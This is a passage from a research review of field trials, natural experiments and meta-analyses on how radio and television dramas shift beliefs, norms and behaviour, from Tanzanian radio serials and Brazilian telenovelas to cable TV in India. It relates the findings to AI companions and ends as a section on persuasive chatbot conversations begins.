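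*A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green, Groves and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in 30 remote villages in Tanzania's Tanga region. The researchers measured the same people twice after the drama to see which effects faded. Local writers had built the story around a charismatic girl and the Islamic teaching that a woman must consent to her marriage. The researchers invited 1,200 villagers to a two-hour listening session, and 83 per cent came. Half the villages heard this drama, and the other half heard one about HIV.

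Interviewers described to villagers a wealthy man who offers a family money to marry their daughter. In the comparison villages, only 15 per cent approved of the marriage, but 43 per cent thought others in their community would accept it. Few respondents had heard much about the issue from other sources. Tanzania's highest court upheld a ban on marriage before 18 in October 2019, but fewer than 6 per cent of respondents knew of the ruling the following year.

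Two weeks after the session, support for forced marriage was 9 percentage points lower in villages that had heard the drama about it, and support for early marriage was 5 points lower. People in these villages were also 6 points less likely to think that others supported forced marriage and 5 points less likely to think that others supported early marriage, though both differences were only marginally significant. They were 8 points more likely to expect others to report such marriages to local officials. Support for women's equality at school and at work also rose, an effect the researchers had not found with an earlier set of dramas in Uganda.

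Fifteen months later the effects had shrunk. People who had heard the drama were still significantly more opposed to early and forced marriage than those who had not, but they were no longer more likely to think their community rejected it or to say they would report an underage marriage. Green and colleagues suggest that the two lost effects may be connected, since reporting a neighbour is harder for someone who thinks the village would side with the neighbour.

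This is nearly the reverse of the result in Rwanda, where a year of listening changed norms but not beliefs. The different topics may explain some of the contrast. Most Tanzanian villagers already disapproved of forced marriage and only had to become firmer about it, whereas Rwandans would have had to revise their understanding of events that had killed their relatives. Timing may also matter. Paluck's participants met to listen every month until the survey, which regularly reminded them what their neighbours thought, while the Tanzanians met only once.

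The researchers also tested the HIV drama that served as the placebo, using the forced-marriage drama as its comparison. They cut the HIV drama, a Swahili serial called *Wahapahapa*, to under two hours. In it, Ray, a young musician, learns that he has HIV, tells his girlfriend, employer and friends, and goes to a clinic for treatment instead of a traditional healer. Attendance was almost identical for the two dramas, and nobody knew beforehand which one they would hear, so the researchers could directly compare the people who attended in each set of villages.

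After two weeks, listeners knew more about HIV and were more willing to tell others if they had it, but the largest effect was on what they wanted from government. They were 16 percentage points more likely to vote for an imaginary candidate who promised HIV medicine over one who promised better roads or less crime. The forced-marriage drama produced no comparable rise in support for a candidate who campaigned against early marriage. Perhaps villagers with few clinics nearby could easily picture a politician supplying medicine but saw marriage as a family matter.

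SantaMaria, Ringo and colleagues tested the shortest drama, which lasted 90 seconds, in *The effect of radio dramas on willingness to report intimate partner violence* (2026). They played it to some of 1,009 villagers in the same region during a 45-minute interview, and played nothing to the rest. In the drama, a young woman reports her husband's violence to the police after friends tell her that the police treated them well. Among villagers who did not hear it, fewer than one in ten advised a woman in that position to go to the police. The drama raised that share by 8.9 percentage points.

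The drama changed almost nothing else. Listeners were no more likely to recommend going to the village chairperson, or to say that a witness should report the violence. Their views on whether such violence is acceptable stayed the same, as did their expectations of how the husband, his family and the police would react. SantaMaria and colleagues conclude that a short drama works by giving people a specific action to copy. But some people may simply have repeated the answer they had just heard, since the interviewer played a recording of a woman taking that action shortly before asking what a woman should do.

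Across these trials, more hours did not reliably bring more change. Sixteen hours of drama in Rwanda did not change beliefs about violence, while two hours in Tanzania changed attitudes to marriage for over a year. The dramas covered very different subjects and the researchers asked very different questions, so this comparison does not show that length has no effect. But the results also cannot be used to estimate how much a sixth month with a character adds to the effect of the first.

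### Whether the audience needs company

A drama can change listeners by persuading them directly or by convincing them that other people are changing. The indirect route works best when everyone knows that everyone else has heard the same thing. A woman who learns from a drama that she can object to a neighbour's violence may still keep quiet until she believes that her other neighbours would back her.

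In 2013 a researcher working with UNESCO tried to separate the two routes in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous town in Oaxaca, Mexico. The town's loudspeaker played a soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some homes. The researcher gave randomly selected families there the same drama on CD and let them think that few others, if any, had received it. Randomly selected families within range of the loudspeaker received an invitation to hear the broadcast together near the town hall.

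The CD had no detectable effect. Families invited to the meeting scored 0.45 SD higher than those given the CD on a combined measure of opposition to violence against women. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group, and much more likely to think that their neighbours saw the violence as a serious problem. Only about one in four invited households sent anyone to the meeting, but the others could hear the loudspeaker from home, so knowing that the whole town was listening may have mattered more than attending. Families who could hear the loudspeaker but weren't invited also changed, though less consistently.

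The families invited to listen together at the meeting also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. They may have learned from the event how common such violence was.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for the same social route in Nigeria and did not find it. In half of the *Shuga* locations, they followed the episodes with clips of young people elsewhere praising the show's message and charts of how many viewers agreed with it. This made no difference. They also let half of the *Shuga* viewers bring up to two friends, and about half of them did. That did not change attitudes or behaviour either, although people who came with a friend of the opposite sex learned more about HIV. Friends who had not seen the series may have learned a few facts from those who had, but their attitudes did not change.

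The shared audience accounted for the whole effect in one trial and none of it in the other, most likely because the trials dealt with different subjects. Someone can take an HIV test without telling anybody, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that social norms may matter little in such private decisions. Stepping in when a neighbour beats his wife is a public act, and the consequences for the person who does it depend on how others react.

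The trials also differ in what they compared. Everyone who saw *Shuga* watched it in a hall that could hold about 100 people. The clips and guests added social information to viewing that was already shared. The results show that this addition made no difference, but they don't show whether people would have responded the same way at home. Only the Mexican trial included people who heard the drama privately, and it was small, with 200 households in one town. Exposure was also not random, because the hillside determined who could hear the loudspeaker. The researcher found the two parts of town similar in other respects, but some unmeasured difference could still have contributed to the result.

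The 15-month results from Tanzania complicate the case for shared listening. Those villagers heard the forced-marriage drama as a group, yet only the change in what they thought their neighbours believed disappeared. Just 40 people in each village were invited. Everyone else went on behaving as before, and seeing this every day may have corrected the listeners' impression that opinion had shifted. Unlike a single session, a serial that a whole district follows for years would keep supplying evidence of a new norm.

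### Companions used alone

The user of an AI companion has no shared audience, and so most resembles a family with the CD in these trials. If the Mexican result holds more widely, a companion would have trouble changing beliefs about what a community will tolerate or prompting actions that are risky to take alone.

A companion could try to make up for the lack of a crowd by describing what other people think. Two of the trials included something similar, with poor results. In Quialana, the characters stated what the townspeople believed about violence, and families who heard this on the CD did not change. The charts shown after *Shuga* gave viewers real figures on other people's opinions but added nothing to the series' effect. A user told by a companion that "most people round here agree" would likewise have to trust the claim without a crowd to confirm it.

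Private decisions are a more promising target for AI characters. *Shuga* changed what people knew about HIV and whether they took a test, apparently without much help from changing norms. A user can likewise book a test or change a diet without consulting anyone. It is still unclear whether the result would carry over to someone alone with a phone, because *Shuga*'s viewers watched in a hall with their peers and may have paid closer attention or taken the subject more seriously as a result.

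The CD's failure is weak evidence about the effect of a character that can reply. Families heard a recording for less than an hour, on one day, and could not ask it anything. A companion can talk with someone for months, and can also provide the kind of discussion that Rogers and colleagues thought was so important in Tanzania. But a wife who talked about *Twende na Wakati* with her husband was talking to the man who had to agree to use contraception. A companion can help her prepare for that conversation but cannot replace him in it.

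AI influencers and serials made with AI have a shared audience. Readers can tell from the thousands of comments under a post that others have seen it and how they reacted, much as families in Quialana knew from the loudspeaker that the town was listening. The same message might therefore work through perceived norms when an influencer posts it, but only through direct persuasion when a companion delivers it in private. The size of that difference is unknown because no trial has yet assigned some people to follow a serial alone for months and others to follow the same serial together.

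## Studies of commercial television serials watched over years

The longest field trial followed its audience for two years, and in most of the others the researchers chose the drama and gathered the listeners. Viewers of commercial television have chosen to return to fictional characters for decades. Researchers couldn't withhold soap operas from half a country's population for that long, so they look for natural experiments, in which a historical accident gives one group the programmes before another.

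### Accidents that resemble experiments

Suppose a transmitter brings a television network to one district in 1980, and a second district gets the network in 1985. Between 1979 and 1984, the share of women who give birth each year falls from 12 to 10 per cent in the first district and from 14 to 13 per cent in the second. The extra fall of 1 percentage point is the estimated effect of the network. Comparing each district with its own past removes lasting differences between them, such as religion, and subtracting the second district's fall removes the effect of anything that lowered births in both. The results for *Twende na Wakati* were calculated the same way, but a national rollout lets researchers compare thousands of areas instead of relying on Dodoma alone for comparison.

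The estimate is right only if births in the two districts would have fallen equally without the transmitter, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. It fails if the network goes first to places where births are already falling faster, or if a clinic opens in the same year. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether births in the two districts fell at the same rate beforehand. They can also run a placebo test, repeating the calculation as if the network had arrived some years earlier. If this shows an effect before anyone could watch the programmes, something else is causing it.

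When a programme airs nationwide on the same night, researchers can only compare groups in which different shares of people watch it. Because people choose whether to watch, researchers need an instrument, something that raises viewing but has no other connection with the outcome. The hillside in Quialana that blocked the loudspeaker came close to being one. A local preference for a particular channel is riskier, because it may be correlated with other things that affect the outcome.

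### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a policy of reducing births. The share of households with a television rose from 8 per cent in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991, and most of the country watched the evening telenovelas of one network, Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used Globo's gradual expansion to estimate how much its arrival in an area reduced births.

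Families in telenovelas were far smaller than real ones. La Ferrara and colleagues coded 115 serials from the two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999, and found that 72 per cent of the leading women aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. Many of the writers wanted to challenge traditional values, but the researchers note in their 2008 draft that the serials did not explicitly deal with family planning. The families were small partly because a plot usually followed four or five of them, and larger ones would have meant too many characters. Viewers noticed the pattern. In an earlier study, women asked to portray television families using photographs and drawings made them small, rich and happy, and made ordinary families larger, poorer and unhappy.

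Globo supplied the location, range and starting year of each of its transmitters. Its signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues took a sample of women from the 1991 census and used the ages of the children living with them to work out which women had given birth in each of the previous 12 years.

The blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes a published finding that coverage by the television network Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling was associated with a similar reduction. Globo's arrival could account for about 7 per cent of Brazil's overall fall in fertility.

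A drop of half a percentage point means five fewer births a year for every 1,000 women. That is less than 0.02 standard deviations, an effect that random variation would easily hide in a trial of 2,000 people. It led to many fewer births only because it applied to millions of women year after year. Like an intention-to-treat effect, the estimate includes households that had no television, so the effect on regular viewers was probably larger.

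The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. In the 2008 draft's estimates, it was about 1.4 percentage points for a woman with no schooling and disappeared at seven or eight years of schooling. Women under 25 showed no clear change. Among those aged 25 to 34, the chance of a birth fell by 0.9 points from an average of 13.5 per cent, and among those aged 35 to 44 it fell by 0.7 points from 5.7 per cent. Women seem to have started families at the same age as before but stopped having children earlier.

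Globo reached the most developed areas first, and fertility was already lower there. This would bias the estimate only if fertility was also falling faster in those areas. The researchers point out that governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious link to local births. Their checks also support the estimate, since fertility did not start to fall in an area until the signal arrived, future coverage did not predict current births, and coverage of a neighbouring area made no difference. This makes Brazil the most convincing natural experiment on television serials.

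The evidence is less clear on whether the effect grew as people watched for longer. One analysis in the draft shows the birth rate dropping soon after Globo arrived and staying lower by a similar amount for ten years, which does not look like the slow build-up Gerbner expected. In another, each extra year of coverage during a woman's thirties lowered her yearly chance of a birth by about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, ten years of coverage would prevent about four-fifths of births to women aged 30 to 49. That effect is implausibly large, so the second analysis probably also reflects some other change over the same years.

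### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used surveys from rural India between 2001 and 2003 that, unlike the Brazilian census, covered women's attitudes as well as behaviour. Jensen and Oster found that after cable television arrived in a village, women were less likely to say wife-beating was acceptable or to want their next child to be a boy. Women also reported fewer pregnancies and more say over matters such as spending and visits to friends. School enrolment rose among younger children.

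These changes appeared within a year of cable's arrival, which is surprisingly fast for attitudes that many scholars consider deeply rooted. The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 villages, but the estimates depend on the 21 villages that got cable during the survey, which is a small number to support conclusions about so many outcomes.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reran the analysis in *All You Need is Cable TV?* and reproduced most of the results. They also found that cable had no effect on women without schooling, who made up 53.8 per cent of those surveyed. In Brazil, by contrast, the effect was largest among the least educated. Globo's telenovelas used everyday language and familiar settings, which may have made them easier for poor women to relate to than the mix of programmes on Indian cable. Indian women without schooling may also have had less access to a television or less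 freedom to act on what they saw. Neither study can establish why the results differed.

The re-analysis also raised doubts about how Jensen and Oster had measured attitudes to violence. Their index combined six questions about when a husband may beat his wife, and only three of the answers changed after cable arrived. The largest change was on a question the paper had misdescribed. Jensen and Oster said it was about a wife whose parents had not given the expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without this question, the effect on the index was smaller and only marginally significant. The re-analysis found no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation.

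Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, had criticised an earlier version of the re-analysis in a post on the bank's blog, *How scientific are scientific replications?* He objected that Iversen and Palmer-Jones had dropped the question with the strongest result and then called the overall result fragile. They had also run 54 tests on subgroups of women to argue that watching television did not explain the changes, and Özler calculated that almost none of these results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. He quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the effect statistically insignificant.

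Jensen and Oster are more convincing about the index. The misdescribed question is still about whether beating is acceptable, so the mistake affects how to interpret the result more than whether there is one. The finding on school enrolment is weaker. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found problems in how the original paper constructed the enrolment data, and the results shrank when they corrected these and allowed for school quality. They also warn that a survey with so little power to detect small effects can produce significant results by chance. Cable probably changed some attitudes among women with at least some schooling, but the size of the change is uncertain.

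### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

MTV's reality series *16 and Pregnant* began in 2009. Each episode followed a different pregnant American teenager, and a spin-off, *Teen Mom*, followed several of them for years. The series aired nationwide from the start, so Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, relied on differences in viewing between local areas. As their instrument, they used the size of each area's MTV audience before the series began, which predicted how many people there would watch it.

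In a working paper, Kearney and Levine concluded that MTV's *16 and Pregnant* had reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent, which was 24 per cent of the total decline over the period. Their estimate in an earlier draft, which Wellesley College publicised in *Teen Mom Study*, was 5.7 per cent, or about a third of the decline. They also found that the series led to more searches and tweets about birth control and abortion, which suggests how it may have reduced births.

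Earlier MTV viewing is a valid instrument only if it was linked to later changes in teenage births solely through the series. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016) argued in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* that it was also linked in other ways. In a later version, *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020), they added data from earlier years and ran placebo tests. The method produced an "effect" of *16 and Pregnant* long before the series aired. Teenage births were apparently already following a different path in places where MTV was popular.

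Kearney and Levine answered their critics in a 2016 paper also called *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* They noted that the critics had reproduced the original results. They argued that trends did not diverge during the years they had studied, and that a false result in one earlier period did not rule out a real break when the series began.

That last point is fair, since a method can give a wrong answer for one period and a right one for another. But the placebo result leaves no good way to tell how much of the 4.3 per cent came from the series. The evidence from social media is weaker. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger and colleagues included the weeks without new episodes, and the link between the programme and online interest became insignificant or negative. The original study's arithmetic is still correct, and the series may have prevented some births, but these results do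 not support the claim that it caused a large part of the national decline.

### Heavy viewers and their beliefs

Researchers mostly test Gerbner's cultivation theory with surveys. They ask people how much television they watch and what they believe about topics such as the danger of crime, then calculate the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Morgan and Shanahan, in *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, found an average correlation of 0.09. Including studies from the decades since, the average is about 0.11, and it has hardly changed despite the arrival of cable and streaming.

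A correlation of 0.11 means that someone who watches one SD more than average tends to hold the belief about 0.11 SD more strongly. Differences in viewing would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in belief. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, pooled 66 samples and found a similar average correlation of 0.123. The relationship was stronger for particular kinds of content than for social media use in general, and weaker in studies that measured active use. Talking to an AI companion is an active use, but the studies were not about chatbots.

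None of these correlations establishes that viewing changes beliefs. Fear of crime could itself cause the viewing, if people who are afraid stay in and watch more television. Someone who is out of work and lives in a rough neighbourhood may also have both more reason to fear crime and more time to watch. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, and crude measures of income or neighbourhood leave some confounding in place. Poverty and poor health could have produced the same average correlation for fifty years, so its stability does not show that viewing is the cause.

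The correlation could also understate television's effect, because surveys compare heavy viewers with light viewers, who still watch some television and talk to people who watch more. If television had shifted everyone's beliefs equally, the correlation would be zero. The Brazilian study avoids this problem because it includes areas that had no Globo signal.

### The characters, the message or television itself

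Natural experiments cover years of voluntary viewing by whole populations, and the Brazilian one records births rather than what people tell an interviewer soon after watching a drama. But along with its serials, Globo's signal brought news, advertisements for things that a family with fewer children could better afford, and a reason to stay up late. La Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of the serials from the effect of the network's arrival, and they offer several indirect tests.

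The most striking finding concerns children's names. The researchers compared the 20 most common names among children born in each area in 1994 with those of the main characters in that year's telenovelas. At least one name matched in 33 per cent of the areas with Globo, against 8.5 per cent of the areas without it. Only 47 areas in this comparison lacked the signal, but the gap remained large when the researchers compared areas within the same state. Parents evidently paid attention to the characters. However, naming a baby after a character is much easier than deciding to stop having children, and it requires no change of belief.

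Globo reduced births more among women who were within four years of the age of a leading female character from the previous year. The heroines' ages went up and down from year to year, so a steady national trend cannot easily explain this result. Neither can advertising or late nights, unless they happened to affect the same age groups in the same years. This is the study's best evidence that the characters themselves mattered, and it fits the idea that people identify more with someone like themselves. Births also fell more after years in which a heroine rose in society, which suggests that the plot mattered too.

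The researchers also examined SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no significant effect on births, and they suggest that viewers identified less with foreign characters. In areas without Globo, however, SBT was estimated to reduce a woman's yearly chance of giving birth by 0.4 percentage points, not far from Globo's effect. So few of these areas had SBT that this estimate is very imprecise, and SBT may have had no effect or nearly as much as Globo.

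Even if the telenovelas caused the fall in births, the census cannot show what women came to believe. Some may have decided that a small family was better. Others may have wanted the comfortable life they saw on screen, or assumed that everyone else was having fewer children, an impression that telenovelas with audiences of 60 to 80 million could easily create.

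## Pooled experiments on stories: how large the effects are and how long they last

The trials and natural experiments described so far each tested one drama or network on one population, and their results vary too much to show the effect of a typical drama. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Rahmani and colleagues pooled 377 findings from 77 randomised experiments on radio, television and film dramas, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. Oschatz and Marker pooled only 14 experiments, but each experiment measured people both straight after a message and again later.

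### The average effect of a drama

Of the 77 experiments, 63 compared a drama with an unrelated programme or with nothing. On average, the drama moved people 0.236 SD towards its message, enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages compatible with the data, runs from 0.139 to 0.332. The table breaks this average down.

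| Findings | Average effect (SD) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.114 to 0.484 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Priorities | 0.163 | −0.129 to 0.455 |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 | −0.185 to 0.301 |
| Laboratory | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
| Online | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 |
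| Field | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |
| Measured at once | 0.268 | 0.168 to 0.368 |
| Measured later | 0.199 | 0.033 to 0.364 |

Beliefs moved at least as much as attitudes did, which gives some support for applying these results to beliefs. An older meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found a similar effect, with an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding the belief it supports, or about 0.35 SD.

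Perceived norms hardly changed, but only eight experiments measured them, and the estimate is too imprecise to contradict Paluck's finding that a year of *Musekeweya* changed norms in Rwanda. Many of the pooled experiments also lacked the shared audience that seemed to matter in Quialana.

Rahmani and colleagues did not find that small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, which would have suggested that failed studies had gone unpublished. But one of their coding rules may have raised the average effect. When theory did not predict the direction of a drama's effect, they recorded only its size, so these findings could never count as negative. They also note that the changes were specific to the issue in the drama, with few examples of a story changing broader values.

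Dramas made to persuade had about the same effect (0.233 SD) as dramas made to entertain (0.241 SD). Ordinary entertainment can therefore shift opinions too, which matters because most AI companions have no message to deliver. However, the comparison does not establish that trying to persuade makes no difference, because the two kinds of drama mostly dealt with different subjects. Nearly all the health experiments used purpose-made dramas, while nearly all the prejudice experiments used existing shows.

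### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

The average effect in field experiments was about a third of the average in laboratory experiments, and its interval includes zero. People in a laboratory have little to do but watch, and the same researcher who shows them the drama then asks for their opinion. Meeting a character at home, between other activities, is more like the field experiments.

Part of the gap may come from what researchers chose to test. Laboratory experiments more often used commercial entertainment, as did most studies of prejudice, and dramas seemed to reduce prejudice more than they changed other outcomes. Wilke, Green and Tan (2021), in *Encouraging Community Action Against Teacher Absenteeism*, avoided this problem by testing the same three videos in both settings. The videos, each about four minutes long, showed Ugandan parents working together to get absent teachers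 back into the classroom. Interviewers showed them on a tablet to some of 689 villagers and asked questions shortly afterwards. For the field test, the researchers played the videos during commercial breaks in films at a free six-week festival, which more than 10,000 adults attended in 112 villages.

Villagers who saw the videos on a tablet became much more willing to act, such as by raising the problem at a village meeting. The effect was smaller at the festival but remained two months later, when viewers scored 0.042 points higher on an index of willingness to act. Wilke and colleagues report this as 0.4 SD, but they divided by the standard deviation of village averages, which vary much less than individual scores. That figure is therefore not comparable with the others in this section.

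The gap between villages had not narrowed after eight months, but it was limited to the subject of the videos. Viewers did not come to see school funding in general as a higher priority. The study also does not fully isolate the effect of the setting. The tablet viewers answered within minutes and the festival audience after at least two months, so the effect could look weaker in the field partly because it had more time to fade.

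### Whether the effects fade

The averages in the table may understate how much effects fade, because the immediate and delayed measurements come largely from different experiments. The average effect was 0.268 SD in experiments that measured people immediately and 0.199 SD in those that waited, a difference that is not statistically significant. Suppose researchers follow up only on powerful dramas, whose effects start at 0.40 SD and fade to 0.20 SD. The pooled comparison would then show a small drop even though the effects that were tracked had halved.

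Online experiments almost never took later measurements, so they contribute to the immediate average but hardly at all to the later one. The later measurements were taken between one week and two years after the drama, so their average gives little indication of how quickly the effect fades. The interval around that average is wide enough to include both an effect close to zero and one larger than the immediate average.

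Following the same people over time is more informative. Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term results, as they did after the forced-marriage drama in Tanzania. Some effects still lasted more than a year.

A message's effect on beliefs can start to fade within hours. In the experiments in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), participants received either a story about a single case or a statistic summarising many cases. After one day, the statistic's effect on their beliefs had shrunk by 73 per cent and the story's by 32 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to memory. A companion that tells a user about its cousin's bad reaction to a medicine might therefore have more effect on the user's beliefs the next day than one that quotes the rate of side effects, even if both were equally convincing at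 the time.

### Stories against plain messages

Oschatz and Marker found that stories persuade more than a leaflet or a talk with the same content, as we would expect if stories persuade in some special way. The advantage was 0.14 SD (interval 0.048 to 0.239) after a single exposure and 0.16 SD (0.062 to 0.261) when researchers asked again between one and 180 days later.

A lead can hold steady while both effects fade. For example, a story's effect might start at 0.40 SD and a leaflet's at 0.26, then fall to 0.25 and 0.10 after two months. The lead would have gone from 0.14 to 0.15, although both messages would have lost much of their effect. Oschatz and Marker favour this explanation.

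The lead may not be steady. Oschatz and Marker also tested whether it was smaller after longer delays, and found a statistically significant decline of 0.002, which they describe as close to zero. But they measured the delay in days. If the decline is per day, as it appears to be, it would add up to about 0.12 SD over two months and erase most of the lead.

Rahmani and colleagues found a larger average advantage for stories, 0.231 SD (interval −0.133 to 0.595), but concluded that it was unproven. The two reviews therefore differ more on whether the advantage could be due to chance than on its size. Rahmani and colleagues also left out printed stories, which were used in six of the 14 studies in Oschatz and Marker's review. In the other eight, which used audio or video, the immediate advantage was only 0.08 SD and could also have been due to chance.

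Neither review found an advantage of stories in changing beliefs that was distinguishable from zero. Rahmani and colleagues estimated it at 0.008 SD, and Oschatz and Marker at 0.02 immediately and 0.11 later. Oschatz and Marker did find an advantage in attitudes, intentions and later behaviour. All but two of their studies concerned health, so the result may not hold for politics or for beliefs about other people.

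A story's main advantage may be that more people choose to take it in. Suppose a health agency offers 1,000 people a leaflet and another 1,000 a drama, and each shifts the people who take it in by 0.2 SD. If 100 people read the leaflet and 500 watch the drama, the average shift across all 1,000 people is 0.02 SD for the leaflet and 0.10 SD for the drama, a fivefold difference due entirely to audience size.

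Several experiments partly support this idea, since participants enjoyed stories more than plain messages. In one, viewers found a story film about detecting cervical cancer more interesting than an instructional one. But none of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled both compared the two formats and let people decline to watch, so they cannot show how much users' voluntary returns add to an AI character's persuasive effect. How long users stay, and whether they leave if the character keeps bringing up the same subject, could matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

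### How much absorption contributes

Green and Brock's theory predicts that stories persuade more than plain messages because people become absorbed in them, which the theory calls transportation. Oschatz and Marker tested this prediction with the studies that had measured transportation. People who received a story were 0.21 SD more absorbed than people who received a plain message, and being 1 SD more absorbed was associated with a shift of 0.05 SD towards the message. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 SD as the part of the story's advantage that passed through transportation, while the remaining 0.13 SD came from something else. At the later measurement, the part due to transportation was no longer distinguishable from zero.

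The test was weak because it relied on only about half of the 14 studies and had little chance of detecting a small effect. People also rated their own absorption, and errors in such ratings tend to make the link with persuasion look weaker than it is. The result doesn't contradict Green and Brock's finding that the readers most absorbed in a story changed most, because that finding came from comparing readers of the same story.

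Having to reply probably makes a companion's users less absorbed, but the small estimate tentatively suggests that this would reduce the companion's influence only slightly.

### False claims that gain belief over time

A few experiments have found that the effects of stories grow over time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 58 people a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters also made claims about 16 factual topics. Eight of the claims were true and eight were false, including one that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read a story that mentioned none of these topics. Half of the participants rated the claims on a nine-point scale immediately, and the other half did so two weeks later.

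Readers who answered immediately were 0.34 points further from the truth on the false claims than people who had read the other story. Among those who answered two weeks later, the difference was 0.61 points. Appel and Richter call this an absolute sleeper effect because the effect grew over time. In a relative sleeper effect, one effect only fades more slowly than another. They suggest that readers at first discount a claim because they know it comes from fiction, then forget the source but remember the claim.

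The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A different group of 29 people answered at each of the two times. The statistically significant result was a wider gap between true and false claims, partly because readers had also become slightly more accurate about the true ones. On the false claims alone, the increase of 0.27 points is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

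A later study did find the same pattern. Pacific Standard's *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility* describes how Jakob Jensen and colleagues showed 147 students an episode of the legal drama *Boston Legal* in which an EpiPen fails to stop a child's fatal allergic reaction. Students who answered two weeks later were more likely to doubt the device than those who answered immediately.

A third test had mixed results. Morris and Evans (2014), in *Our House of Cards?*, randomly assigned 87 students to watch the first episode of *House of Cards*, a series about a scheming congressman, or an episode of *The Office*. Viewers questioned after two weeks agreed more than those questioned immediately that politics is too complicated to understand. But the US government shut down during those two weeks, and the comparison group had answered before most of the shutdown, so the news may have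 caused the difference.

By contrast, three beliefs about politicians shifted at first and then partly faded. Immediately after the episode, viewers were much more likely to agree that effective politicians must be ruthless, manipulative and scheming. Morris and Evans concluded that these beliefs had returned to normal within two weeks. In their averages, however, about 40 to 60 per cent of the initial shift remained, though with so few students it was no longer statistically significant.

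The explanation based on forgetting is also in doubt. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* reports that sensational headlines made people less likely to believe a piece of information at first, but their belief had risen two weeks later. It rose even among people the researchers reminded of the headline, so forgetting the source cannot be the whole cause.

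Researchers have replicated the immediate effect more successfully. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications of an earlier experiment, and in all three, students became more accepting of what fictional characters said. Correcting a false story may not undo its influence. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) describes an experiment in which people evaluated imaginary companies. False stories about a company continued to affect their opinions after the researchers revealed that the stories were false, whereas false figures had little effect even before they were corrected. A claim from fiction can clearly keep influencing readers who know it is fiction, but it is much less certain that their belief in it grows over time.

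### One sitting and many

Oschatz and Marker excluded any study with repeated exposure. Most of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled used a single episode, film or short video. The exceptions include *Musekeweya* in Rwanda, a health podcast that Ugandan parents followed for seven to ten weeks, and a Tanzanian television series about young entrepreneurs with 11 weekly episodes. The Tanzanian series made students more interested in business but discouraged them from investing in schooling. Rahmani and colleagues compared experiments by topic, setting, timing and purpose, but not by how many hours people watched or listened.

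The effect of repeated sittings cannot be estimated by multiplying the effect of one sitting by their number. Suppose each weekly conversation with a character adds 0.11 SD, close to the field average, and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next one. The total would level off at 0.22 SD within a couple of months, however long the conversations continued. If only a tenth faded each week, the total would approach 1.1 SD, which is hard to believe and would probably require every conversation to be as persuasive as the first. Experiments with a single sitting cannot show whether later conversations add anything.

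A few studies have followed repeated viewing, but they measured moral intuitions (quick reactions to right and wrong) rather than beliefs about facts. In *Repeated exposure to narrative entertainment and the salience of moral intuitions*, Eden, Tamborini and colleagues (2014) showed people an online soap opera over eight weeks and found that it could change how readily these intuitions came to mind. They did not assign viewers fully at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

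An exploratory experiment, *Does repeated exposure to popular media strengthen moral intuitions?*, varied the mix of romantic and action films people watched over nine weeks. Romantic films made viewers more sensitive to four of the five moral intuitions measured, but any exposure to action films seemed to wear these changes away. A companion's message would likewise have to compete with whatever else its user watched, read and heard.

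## Experiments on persuasive AI conversations and how long their effects last

Unlike the dramas in the pooled experiments, a chatbot can answer someone who disagrees. In recent experiments, tens of thousands of people have discussed politics, morals or charity with chatbots instructed to influence them. Most had a single conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot they had never talked to before.

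### Conversation against a written message

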